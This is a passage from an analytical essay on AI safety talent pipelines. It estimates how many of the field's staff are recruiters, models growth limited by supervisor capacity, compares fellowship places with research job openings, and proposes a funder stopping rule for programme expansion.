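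Most programmes score applicants and admit those above a cutoff. Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes use their existing records to compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it, who should be about equally able because the scores are too imprecise to separate them. In one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, the change between early and later scores had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten, and one of the two people who eventually did best had at first seemed below average.

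Suppose 80% of the people just above the cutoff are working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 60% of those just below it. The programme would have raised a borderline applicant's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points. A study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Most cohorts have too few borderline applicants for this, so programmes would have to pool their data. The same study could record how many people in each group became recruiters, which would test whether the programmes themselves make people more likely to become recruiters.

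Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get the most talented people into the field sooner, so the number who would never have entered without it is the wrong measure. Kidd also resisted a commenter's suggestion that MATS choose some fellows at random, because mentors volunteer their time and pick their own fellows. That objection doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters' design, which doesn't need random selection. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated the impact of MATS in detail but has not published its findings.

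Someone with experience at ML4Good raised the better objection that a study of borderline applicants misses most of the programme's value if the best three people in a cohort of 15 do more good than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem right. A study of borderline applicants would show whether a programme should admit more people, but not whether it should exist.

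### A headcount without a category for recruiters

The most detailed public count of the field, from September 2025, measures staff in full-time equivalents. It lists 70 technical organizations with 645 staff, 620 of them at organizations that are still active, and 45 non-technical organizations, including policy and advocacy groups, with 489 staff. Its author had estimated about 400 people for the whole field in 2022.

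The author found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. Readers soon found mistakes. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is listed with 10 technical staff, but someone who works there put the number at about 18. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25, but one of its researchers thought only about a quarter of them worked on relevant questions. The list also omits many Chinese institutes and researchers who work on safety at organizations that don't describe themselves as safety organizations.

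The count also seems too low when compared with MATS's advertisement, which says that more than 200 MATS alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other employers. The count omits RAND and includes only about 240 safety and policy staff across the other seven named organizations. Even allowing for alumni at employers MATS didn't name, the count has probably missed many people inside the AI companies.

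For the pyramid question, the larger problem is that the count has no category for recruiters. It files these five organizations under technical research:

| Organization | Staff listed |
|---|---|
| MATS | 20 |
| Constellation | 18 |
| London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes | 10 |
| PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines | 5 |
| Harvard's AI safety student team | 5 |
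| Total | 58 |

These organizations mostly train, house or organize other people. There is some basis for calling them research organizations, since MATS fellows and staff have co-written more than 115 papers, but most of their staff are recruiters by the definition used here. The count also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Removing the smaller entry leaves 1,099 active staff, of whom 58 are recruiters and 1,041 are not, or about 18 other staff per recruiter.

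But this count leaves out many recruiters. It omits BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, Kairos and about 15 of the roughly 27 training programmes that Kairos and Constellation list, such as ERA, Talos and AI Safety Camp. BlueDot has 20 staff, and Kairos had three until early 2026. If we guess that 80,000 Hours has 30 and that the 15 missing programmes average five each, the number of recruiters rises to 186, with between five and six other people for each recruiter.

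This count covers 2025. Żurek looked for a reliable 2026 estimate in the spring of that year, but the best recent one Żurek found was from 2023, so a 2026 estimate went on Żurek's list of things somebody should publish. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants that it also wants to use to track programme results. The database could eventually provide a better count if it records what kind of work people do.

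### Who counts as a recruiter

The ratio of recruiters to researchers depends heavily on how you count people who recruit or train others part-time. MATS has about 100 mentors in each cohort, and SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, so together they have perhaps 230 mentors. If each spends six hours a week mentoring, the middle of SPAR's range, their time adds up to about 35 full-time jobs while the programmes are running. Counting every mentor as a recruiter would instead move 230 people from the researcher count to the recruiter count.

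| Who counts as a recruiter | Recruiters | Everyone else | Others per recruiter | Recruiter share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the five organizations above | 58 | 1,041 | 18 | 5% |
| Also staff of the missing organizations | 186 | 1,041 | 5.6 | 15% |
| The same, with MATS staff counted as researchers | 166 | 1,061 | 6.4 | 14% |
| 186 staff, plus the hours that mentors spend | 221 | 1,006 | 4.6 | 18% |
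| 186 staff, plus every mentor as a whole person | 416 | 811 | 1.9 | 34% |
| 186 staff, every mentor and 65 student organizers | 481 | 811 | 1.7 | 37% |

The last two rows favour the critics most, but they are hard to defend because they count mentors as recruiters instead of researchers. By that reasoning, a physics department in which every professor supervises a PhD student would employ no physicists. The calculation also assumes that the original count includes all the mentors and that nobody mentors in both programmes.

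Some borderline cases could also change the other rows. Thomas-Walters treats Apart Research as a talent programme, and adding its 40 staff to the 186 recruiters leaves about 4.4 other people per recruiter. The research managers at MATS are harder to classify, but counting none of the 20 MATS staff as recruiters changes the recruiter share by less than two percentage points.

Counting BlueDot's facilitators as recruiters would raise the number of recruiters much more than the hours spent recruiting, since facilitators lead discussions for a few hours a week. Counting hours seems fairer, because the criticism is that recruiting takes up effort that should go into direct work.

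Kairos and Constellation separately estimate that there are a few hundred generalists and a few thousand researchers. If that means 300 and 3,000, generalists make up 9% of the total. If "a few" means anywhere from two to five, the range is 4–20%. Many generalists don't recruit anyone, so the share of recruiters should be lower. The two estimates differ on the size of the field, but if there are 3,000 researchers, 186 recruiters would be only 6% of the total.

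### More money than recruiters

Recruiting looks like a much bigger operation when measured by spending. Bergal's capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. That is more than a third of the roughly $400 million the foundation gave the field that year. Someone who looked only at grants could reasonably conclude that AI safety puts a third of its effort into recruiting.

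At $200,000 a job, $150 million would pay 750 recruiters for a year, about four times the number estimated above. The estimate may be far too low, but more likely most of the money pays for other things. Fellowship money goes to fellows as well as staff, and conference money goes to venues and travel. Some of the team's grants also fund work outside AI safety, or organizations that do more than recruit.

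The gap can be large, as at Kairos, which has $50 million for two years and plans to have 18 staff by the end of 2026. That is about $1.4 million per employee each year, while its generalist jobs pay $105,000 to $200,000, so most of the budget must go to participants, student groups, workshops and new projects. The new grant is more than 50 times as large as its earlier one from Open Philanthropy, so spending on recruiting can also grow much faster than the number of recruiters.

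A fellow's stipend is not wasted if the fellow spends three months doing research that would otherwise not have happened. But fellows are also learning, and some would have done similar work elsewhere. How much of the $150 million counts as direct work depends on the quality of that research, which the alumni data don't measure.

### What recruiter share the figures allow

In the earlier model, the long-run ratio of researchers to recruiters depends only on the recruiter share of new entrants, f. If 15% of the workforce are recruiters, f should therefore be about 0.15. This holds only if recruiters and researchers leave the field at the same rate. More generally, if R recruiters leave at a yearly rate a, S other staff leave at a rate b, and both groups grow at a rate g,

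f/(1 − f) = (R/S) × (g + a)/(g + b).

If a field of 186 recruiters and 1,041 others grows by 25% a year, and 30% of the recruiters but only 10% of the others leave each year, f is 0.22 instead of 0.15. These departure rates are invented, but several people in Bergal's post recruited for a while and then did something else, so recruiters may well leave at a higher rate than others.

The different sources give roughly compatible answers:

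- In the 2024 MATS survey, at most about 21% of respondents were likely to be recruiters.
- The September 2025 headcount gives 5% before the missing organizations are added and 15% afterwards.
- Kairos and Constellation's estimate allows up to 20%, but only if every non-research employee is a recruiter.

For people who get as far as a late-stage fellowship or a paid job, f is therefore probably between about 0.05 and 0.22, which means about 3.5 to 19 other people for every recruiter. An f of 0.5 would require about 1,040 recruiters, even on the smaller estimate of the field's size. That is about 850 more than the recount found, equivalent to more than 40 extra organizations the size of BlueDot, and too many for a careless web search alone to have missed.

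The figures are much less informative about people at an earlier stage. They leave out anyone who takes an introductory course, helps run a student group and then leaves for an unrelated career. If many people do this, recruiting could be taking a lot of effort even though few of the field's professionals are recruiters.

Recruiters' share of the workforce could also be rising. Kairos doubled its staff in six months, plans to double again in the next six, and has noticed many more people moving from research into generalist work. The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year up to 2025. If the number of recruiters doubled from 186 in a year while the rest of the workforce grew by 21%, recruiters' share would rise from 15% to 23%. Most recruiting organizations are probably growing more slowly than Kairos, but nobody has repeated the count to check.

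## How many newcomers research organizations can take in

Some people think the field's growth is limited by how many newcomers research organizations can employ and train. Critics and defenders of recruiting both tend to assume instead that recruiters determine how fast the field grows. An organization with room for ten new researchers will hire ten, whether 50 people apply or 5,000. The field's absorptive capacity is the number of newcomers that organizations can employ and supervise well in a given period. If this capacity is low, turning more or fewer newcomers into recruiters would not put more people into research.

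Recruiting more applicants still helps when the number of jobs is fixed, because employers can choose better people. Suppose employers hire 100 people from 1,000 applicants whose ability follows a normal distribution. If employers ranked everyone perfectly, the average hire would be 1.76 standard deviations above the average applicant. With 2,000 applicants from the same distribution, the figure would be 2.06. But Żurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that even the best hiring methods predict job performance only moderately well. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.5, doubling the applicants improves the average hire by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

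### Why supervision limits growth

The economist Edith Penrose described this kind of limit for companies in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A growing company needs more managers, but new managers aren't much use until they have worked alongside people who know the business. Teaching them takes existing managers' time, so a company that expands too quickly runs badly. This limits how fast the company can grow, but not how large it can eventually get, because this year's new managers can train next year's.

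A junior researcher needs a supervisor who can tell which ideas are worth trying and notice when an experiment is misleading. If a field has 100 senior researchers who each supervise three juniors for three years, it has 300 juniors at any time, and 100 of them finish each year. If one in three of those can then supervise others, the field gains 33 supervisors in the first year, and more applicants wouldn't raise that number.

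The rate falls after that, because the new supervisors' own juniors also need three years. The field has 133 supervisors after one year, 167 after two and 200 after three. Doubling every three years is equivalent to growing by 26% a year. In general, if each supervisor has k juniors for T years and a share q of them become supervisors, the number of supervisors grows each year by

(1 + kq)^(1/T) − 1.

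| Change to the example | Juniors per supervisor | Years of supervision | Share who become supervisors | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 26% |
| Supervisors take more juniors | 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 39% |
| Juniors learn faster | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 41% |
| More juniors go on to supervise | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 36% |
| Supervisors take fewer juniors | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 10% |

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety, and the formula doesn't account for people who leave. It also doesn't include the number of applicants, so recruiters can raise the growth rate only by finding people who learn faster or are more likely to become good supervisors.

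They could also get around the limit by recruiting people who are already senior. An experienced machine-learning researcher who switches to safety might be able to supervise within months. In 2023, about 10% of MATS fellows were postdocs. MATS wanted more, but it relied on the AI safety community to reach them and didn't think the community was doing this well enough.

### What employers told MATS

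In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so they provide less evidence about policy jobs. Teichman reported general impressions, without counting how many people held each opinion.

Technical organizations mostly described the problem in the example above. Many talented juniors want to join, but a senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of mentoring drops, even if the organization has money to hire more. Organizations therefore look for people, most of them already senior, who need almost no supervision, can set their own research direction and will be useful immediately.

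A bad hire takes up scarce supervision time, so employers want strong evidence before they make an offer. They trust a reference from someone they know who has worked with the candidate more than they trust interviews, qualifications or even publications. Academic references don't help much, because professors praise all their students. Fellowships let mentors watch people work, but three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

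Relying on references is reasonable for a single employer. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for the research group Dovetail, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was much easier to hire someone already known than to vet a stranger from the internet. But if every organization relies on references, a good researcher with no contacts may look worse to all of them than an average researcher with a well-known mentor. Some of the apparent shortage of good candidates would then come from employers not having enough information to recognize them.

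Some of the people Teichman interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates as a full fellowship, though the candidates would produce less research. Others wanted every mentor to fill in the same evaluation form, covering qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. Neither idea would create more supervisors, but both could help employers choose the right people for their existing supervisors to take on.

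AI tools may also be reducing the demand for juniors. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers get more out of AI agents because they notice badly designed code, while juniors often accept code that someone later has to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Agents have improved a lot since the interviews, so the change could come sooner.

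This is awkward for research fellowships, because many fellows learn to quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Employers most wanted people with that skill in late 2025, but most of the technical organizations expected people who could create new agendas to become more valuable within two years. If supervisors replace two of their three juniors with AI agents, the growth rate in the table falls from 26% to 10%. Fewer people would then be learning to direct research, though the research itself might still get done.

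When a reader asked whether the previous forecasts, from 2024, had been right, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. Its impression was that the main types of researcher still made sense but demand for each had shifted.

The interviews also contain evidence of limits other than supervision. Some larger organizations had people free to supervise more staff but no permission to create the jobs. AI companies usually had their existing engineers build safety methods into their products, so a fellow from outside had little chance of getting that work. A critic of Kidd's essay on founders argued that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the research nonprofit FAR could take on a great many people, but also thought that much of this hiring would be bad for the world. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, were recruiting for every area of the DeepMind safety team's work.

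### Comparing fellows with vacancies

The September 2025 headcount found 620 people at active technical organizations, and the number had been growing by about 21% a year. Another year at that rate would add 130 jobs. Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows in 2026, or at least 15 for every new job.

The comparison is unfair for several reasons. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* lists the 20 programmes behind the estimate in its footnotes. Several, such as the GovAI and IAPS fellowships, prepare people for policy and governance research, but the 620 leaves out those jobs. Others, such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR, are part-time. In the thread *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, Kidd said that SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Many SPAR participants will go back to a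 degree or an existing job.

The estimate also counts people more than once. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) lists a researcher with a PhD who had already completed fellowships at LASR Labs and MATS, and another fellow who had done both ARENA and MARS.

The figure of 130 jobs is also too low. It comes from a headcount that missed academics and company staff, and it counts only net growth, so it leaves out the vacancies that open when someone quits. The table below compares this narrow calculation with a generous one, which uses the larger estimate of 3,000 researchers and Kidd's growth rate of 25% a year. The other three adjustments are guesses.

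| | Narrow | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Existing researchers | 620 | 3,000 |
| New jobs in a year | 130 | 750 |
| Vacancies from people leaving (10% a year) | Not counted | 300 |
| **Total openings** | **130** | **1,050** |
| Fellowship places | 2,000 | 2,250 |
| Places taken by people doing a second fellowship (20%) | Not counted | 450 |
| Fellows not looking for a job this year (half the rest) | Not counted | 900 |
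| **Fellows looking for jobs** | **2,000** | **900** |
| **Fellows per opening** | **15** | **0.9** |

The published figures are compatible with a severe shortage of jobs and with no shortage at all. For the more selective fellowships, the true ratio of fellows to jobs must be far below 15. At 15 fellows per job, fewer than 7% could find one, but MATS and Clay both report that about 80% stay in the field. That 80% could be much too high and still rule out a ratio of 15.

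The generous version also wrongly treats every opening as suitable for a recent fellow. In the AIS Hiring Snapshot of June 2026, 46% of openings had explicitly senior titles. Removing the same share here leaves about 570 openings for 900 fellows, who would also be competing with people who had never done a fellowship. A moderate shortage of junior jobs therefore seems more likely than either extreme.

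The openings were also very unevenly spread. The snapshot's *Coverage roster* lists 24 at Goodfire, 15 at the Center for AI Safety, 12 at Apollo Research, 6 at the UK's AI institute and 3 at METR. Yet Goodfire and METR were about the same size, with 29 and 31 staff in the headcount. These figures are for a single day, and one advertisement can lead to several hires, but they suggest that how many people an organization takes on depends on its money and plans as well as its number of supervisors.

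### What the rejection rates mean

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) shows where applicants dropped out:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Chose mentors to apply to | 804 | 36.5% |
| Reached a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
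| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people whom mentors ranked went on the waiting list, one for every two who got an offer. They are the best evidence that MATS lacks places. The numbers don't show how many of the 615 who fell just short of a ranking could also have done good research.

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to Kidd's replies to readers of *AI safety undervalues founders*. Transformer reports that applications rose about 20-fold in three years, whereas Kidd's figure of 80% a year implies less than a sixfold rise over three years. Either rate is far above the growth in research jobs.

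Several other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet Żurek found that many take fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places is not the whole problem. The remaining applicants may not have been good enough, or reviewers may have overlooked people who would have done well, because some fellowships receive thousands of applications per cohort and reviewers have little time for each one.

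A high rejection rate can also make a job look less attainable than it is, so hundreds of rejections don't prove that hundreds of capable researchers are going unused. Someone who hires for METR offered to fly people out for an interview, whatever their work history, if they scored well on one of the tests METR gives to AI systems. Many people had said they wanted to work there, but nobody applied. This is only one case, and a hard test may put off the same people who apply to everything else.

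*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* describes how Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder, applied for jobs in 2022 while doing a PhD in machine learning. People said the field needed researchers, so he thought finding a position would be easy, but it wasn't. After running several hiring rounds at Apollo, he concluded that there were many more good applicants than positions.

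In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn estimated that there were about twice as many people who could contribute within a month of being hired as the field had places for. For people who could contribute within half a year with a decent mentor, the estimate was about 20 times the number of places. Hobbhahn called these figures intuitions and, as a new founder who wanted more organizations, had an obvious interest in showing a large shortage of places.

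The difference between 2 and 20 comes from the employer's willingness to teach. Most industries expect new employees to spend a few months learning, and treat that time as an investment. Hobbhahn thought AI safety organizations could be selective and hire only people who were useful from the first day, and that this was convenient for them but a bad sign for the field. MATS's employers were still hiring this way two years later.

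### What it costs the people left out

Even an unsuccessful application takes a lot of work. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded spending 22 hours on MATS alone and did not get an offer. The general form took 4 hours, questions for particular mentors 13, a coding assessment 2 and a work test 3. If each of the 2,203 applicants for the next summer's cohort spent just four hours, together they spent about 8,800 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person.

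Some of the time spent on applications is useful. yeedrag recommends filling out the general form carefully because other fellowships ask similar questions. An applicant who has to write a research proposal may also learn something from it, but the benefit gets smaller with each application.

Applying for jobs can take much longer. *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* is a career-changer's account of looking at 73 openings in the first four months of 2025, applying to 27, and completing seven work tests and eight interviews. The work tests took 27 hours and paid $1,510, which is better treatment than most applicants describe. By then, the career-changer had attended several courses and conferences and had been rejected 50 times in total.

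Another person started trying to move into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mostly applying for jobs and fellowships. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advises people in the same position to find something that needs doing and start without waiting for approval. The advice is only for people who can motivate themselves and have enough savings, so many people with families or debts could not follow it.

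More experienced people can lose more by trying to enter the field. Of 18 professionals interviewed about their attempts, at least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to try, and seven said they had reached a point where they couldn't justify continuing. People who stop may take useful skills with them and be less willing to help the field later.

Rejected applicants often return to introductory courses. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) examines rejection letters from more than 20 programmes and finds that almost half recommend BlueDot. This is good advice for someone who knows little about AI safety, but it doesn't help someone who has already taken BlueDot's courses and narrowly missed a research fellowship. The advice can also make recruiting look more successful than it is, because each person who takes another course adds to the attendance figures without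 getting any closer to a job.

Some programmes do more for the applicants they reject. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter for people with different problems, and invites overqualified applicants to teach. The Horizon Career Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and pays their expenses. A programme without enough room for everyone it wanted could also send the others straight to the interview stage of a similar programme. That would save applicants time and fill some empty places, but it wouldn't create jobs.

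### Graduates who create jobs

People have worried about producing too many AI safety researchers since at least 2022, when an influential memo argued against "mass movement building" because it might lower the quality of the field. By 2023, critics of training programmes also said that there were not enough jobs for graduates and that some graduates would end up making AI more powerful.

MATS agreed that these were real problems and answered each in 2023. It paid much less than an industry internship so as not to attract people who mainly wanted a career in AI. To discourage fellows from simply adopting their mentors' opinions, it asked them to write a plan a month into the in-person programme, explaining which danger their research addressed and how it would help. Its main reply to the charge that there were too few jobs was that alumni were creating them. Three had already started teams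 that could hire others: Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Apollo Research has done what MATS hoped. Its team page now lists 36 staff, of whom 27 are technical, four work on governance and five are in leadership, operations or finance. It has added roughly ten jobs a year since it launched in May 2023. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes plans to expand its new San Francisco office from three people to more than ten by the end of the year, and to open another office in Washington.

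Some of Apollo's staff would otherwise have worked for another safety organization. But if Apollo hires someone from METR, METR has a vacancy to fill, so the field can still gain a job.

There is no evidence that either of the other two teams created jobs on Apollo's scale. The September 2025 headcount lists MIRI's technical research as having closed in 2024, and it doesn't include Leap Labs. The list has many gaps, so the omission may be an oversight.

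Most organizations don't grow as large as Apollo. If the 10% of MATS alumni who have co-founded start-ups worked in pairs, every 100 alumni produced five start-ups. The median technical organization in the headcount has five staff, so five start-ups of that size would provide 25 jobs, including the ten founders' own. To employ all 100 alumni, the start-ups would need to average 20 staff. Founders can therefore add a significant number of places, but existing organizations will still have to take most of the graduates.

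Hobbhahn thought funding many more attempts would cost little, because most of the people involved would otherwise be unable to work on AI safety. If a new organization failed, its staff could take the experience they had gained to another one. To the objection that mentors were the real shortage, Hobbhahn replied that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that many fairly junior researchers would already be good at it. Some of the most capable potential mentors had comfortable jobs at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers.

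This is a good reply to the claim that the number of mentors can't change. But Hobbhahn also suggested that the field should grow tenfold every two years, or more than 200% a year. At three juniors per supervisor, sustaining that rate would require every junior to become a supervisor within about 14 months. Redwood Research had tried to expand fairly quickly and had recently decided to shrink again.

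An organization can also run short of staff again after it finds the money to grow. In a later recruitment post, Apollo Research says that a lack of people is the main limit on its work monitoring AI agents. Apollo doesn't require applicants to have a formal background in AI safety.

### Mentors who look like recruiters

Around 2022, a MATS organizer doubted that the field could support a second similar programme, judging that only about 15 people were capable of mentoring. By summer 2026, MATS alone had about 100 mentors. The organizer may have set the standard too high, but the number of people willing and able to mentor has clearly increased, partly because some earlier fellows have become mentors.

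MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied to mentor in winter 2026. Employers who say that supervisors are scarce could still be right, because mentoring one fellow for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than employing a junior for three years, and some of the people MATS turned down may not have been good enough.

Suppose Ruth, a few years into a research job, starts spending a day a week supervising three juniors, and one of them later does the same. The number of places in the earlier example can grow because some juniors become supervisors in this way, though graduates teaching the next group of graduates may remind a critic of a pyramid scheme. The table compares a field in which one in three trained juniors becomes a supervisor with one in which none do and the original 100 supervisors train everybody.

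| Years | Trained if nobody new supervises | Trained if one in three supervises | Of those, new supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| 6 | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| 9 | 900 | 2,100 | 700 |

If supervising takes a fifth of the new supervisors' time, the field where they supervise has the equivalent of 280 full-time researchers after three years, compared with 300 in the field where they don't. After nine years it has the equivalent of 1,960, compared with 900. Mentors can keep doing research, unlike full-time recruiters, so the field doesn't have to wait long for the benefit.

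New mentors help only if they teach newcomers to do useful research. One participant in the discussion with Kidd thought MATS fellows had been getting worse for several cohorts and that half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed, pointing to rising coding scores, mentor ratings and job placements, but accepted that mentors increasingly looked for people who could run experiments well and cared less whether they understood the field's strategy. Another commenter complained that MATS had replaced mentors who worked on the real problems with mentors who worked on easy ones. If that is true, each generation of mentors could teach the next to run experiments but not to judge which ones are worth running, and the field would take in more people without gaining much useful research.

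Some full-time recruiters also increase the number of newcomers research organizations can take in. MATS's research managers, for example, leave mentors more time for the questions only they can answer. If such help allowed each supervisor to take five juniors instead of three, the growth rate in the example would rise from 26% to 39%. Żurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find and don't have to be great researchers.

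A student organizer who persuades ten more people to apply to MATS does not increase the number of offers, but another good research manager might. The definition used here counts both as recruiters, so we can't tell from the share of recruiters alone whether the field is increasing the number of researchers it can take in.

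## Whether the growth phase ends

Recruiting first is a good plan only if the field later moves most newcomers into direct work. If that is happening, each cohort should have a smaller share of recruiters than the last. Useful research ought also to attract employers who had no part in the recruiting, the closest equivalent in AI safety to Koscot's retail customers, so more of the field's jobs should be funded from outside the small group of donors who built it.

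### Whether fewer newcomers are becoming recruiters

In April 2026, the organizers of the Generator Residency said that fewer people were aiming for non-research jobs than in earlier years. They blamed anxiety about how soon powerful AI would arrive, the growth of research fellowships and the loss of some older routes into such jobs. They gave no figures, and many non-research jobs aren't in recruiting. But if fewer people are aiming to become recruiters in particular, that is roughly what defenders of a recruit-first strategy would predict.

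The organizers saw the decline as a shortage and set out to reverse it. Within months, Kairos reported a major shift of field-building effort towards generalists. A commenter on Bergal's post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had already noticed effort moving towards operations staff, middle managers, policy researchers and recruiters. So the recruiter share may have fallen for a few years and then risen in 2026 because people in the field wanted it to.

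Some of the main funder's staff wanted this too. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that if he had a magic wand, he would move "a decent number of people" from research and policy into capacity-building. In *Building the field of AI safety*, 80,000 Hours praises people who left promising research or policy careers and did even more good as field-builders. They may be right about what the field needs now, but their comments suggest they don't think the recruiting phase is nearly over.

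Figures from Kairos allow a crude test of whether organizers' share of participants falls as programmes grow. Its student-group programme, Pathfinder, has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over and expects to accept well over 500 mentees this round, so it must have started with about 100. Across the two programmes, organizers have gone from about 13% of participants (15 of 115) to about 17% (100 of 600). The starting figures come from different dates and all the numbers are rounded, so the rise may not be real, but there is no sign of a fall.

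Kairos' own staff has also been doubling every six months recently. At that rate, its 12 staff would become 192 in two years, slightly more than the 186 recruiters estimated earlier for the whole field in 2025. Kairos has announced no such plan and aims to have only 18 people by the end of the year. Still, a few organizations growing like this could raise the recruiter share even if every student organizer went into research.

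Part of the growth is a response to people who turned up without much recruiting, often because of events such as the release of Claude Mythos. Kairos has automated more of its screening and expects to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. It thinks short workshops are the best way to get people who have already heard the arguments to change careers. This is still recruiting, but it happens late in the pipeline. A field that was winding down its introductory courses might do a lot of it for a while, but Kairos is not winding its courses down. It also plans to start groups at more top universities and to pay regional organizers to each look after several groups.

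### Who pays for the jobs

AI companies and governments already employ many safety researchers. Google DeepMind's safety team was hiring in every area of its work in July 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute had six openings on the day of the June snapshot. Both are among the employers of more than 200 MATS alumni. Sales, investment or taxes pay for these jobs, so most of the jobs would survive if the field's founding donors stopped giving.

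This is the best evidence that the growth phase could end well, but it doesn't show a trend, because each figure describes a single moment. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to count the field's jobs each year by who pays for them, and see whether the number paid for by companies and governments is growing faster than the rest.

People also disagree about whether a job at an AI company should count as a success. One commenter on Bergal's post hoped that recent recruiting would send few people to these companies. Someone who thinks safety staff mainly help a company sell its models would see such hiring as proof that the field is training workers for the wrong employers. This objection applies less to government jobs.

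Nonprofits are finding some new donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments made in 2025 to a research nonprofit that also runs events for the field. The supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money, this only slightly reduces reliance on the founding donors. FAR.AI plans to spend the money on field-building as well as research, so even a wide range of donors wouldn't necessarily lower the recruiter share.

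The new donations that some people expect from Anthropic's staff raise a similar problem. They would make the field less dependent on one foundation, and the commenter on Bergal's post who predicted them expected still more money to come in as the public became aware of the risks of AI. But the commenter saw this as a reason to recruit more now, since programmes such as MATS can snowball.

That is sensible advice if the money arrives and goes to research. The risk is that each expected increase in funding becomes a reason to train more people, and having more trained people then becomes a reason to ask for more funding. Growth could continue this way for a long time without anyone deciding that it should.

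### A rule for stopping

Coefficient Giving and Kairos have both explained at length why they want to grow, but neither Bergal's post nor the Kairos announcement says what result would make them stop. Kairos does promise to change its plans if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. Its grant lasts two years, after which Coefficient Giving will have to decide whether to renew it.

One reader who wished Kairos luck warned it against growing too quickly. The reader wrote that if it did, it should be ready to fire people afterwards rather than be stuck with an organization nobody knows how to steer. The reader also suspected that Kairos was overestimating how clear its measures of success were in so many new areas.

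Another reader asked how Kairos would stop the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. A university organizer replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome and encourages them to ask whether they should work at AI companies at all. The organizer also thought training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worth it, because safety is more neglected.

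The reader thought this missed the point, and imagined that AI progress needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers. High salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities, so safety researchers would be the ones in short supply. Each extra one would let companies employ nine more capabilities researchers, and a programme that trained equal numbers of both would speed up AI. The reader wanted the field to encourage people who thought they were making things worse to leave. But the one-to-nine argument depends on companies being unable to advance without safety staff. If they would go ahead with fewer, training more doesn't speed up AI.

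A stopping rule could be fairly simple, as long as it was based on the results of the most recent growth rather than the overall average. Suppose a programme trains 250 people a year, of whom 40 find direct work. The next year it trains 500, and 44 find direct work. The 250 extra places have put only four more people into direct work, though the funder might still be content with the overall success rate of 9%. A funder could announce in advance that it will reverse any expansion whose extra places lead to fewer than, say, 20 extra people in direct work within 18 months. It would then check results before paying for more growth, as Hoffman wanted.

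The rule would need to account for other programmes. If SPAR's extra graduates took jobs that MATS fellows would otherwise have had, SPAR would pass the test without adding anyone to the field. A funder that supports both could look at their combined numbers, and Coefficient Giving is in a good position to do that.

### How universities kept growing

For decades, universities have trained more researchers than they can employ. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, measured this surplus using the basic reproduction number, R₀, from epidemiology. For a disease, R₀ is the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune, and an epidemic grows if R₀ is above one. For a professor, R₀ is the number of new PhDs the professor trains over a career, and one of those PhDs is enough to replace the professor.

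The calculation needs only two counts and an average career length, which is usually put at 20 years:

R₀ = 20 × (PhDs awarded in a year ÷ number of professors)

If a department with 10 professors awards four PhDs a year, R₀ is 8. If the number of professors stays constant, one graduate in eight can become a professor there or somewhere similar. Larson and colleagues found an R₀ of 7.8 for American engineering, which on the same assumption gives a graduate a 12.8% chance of becoming a professor.

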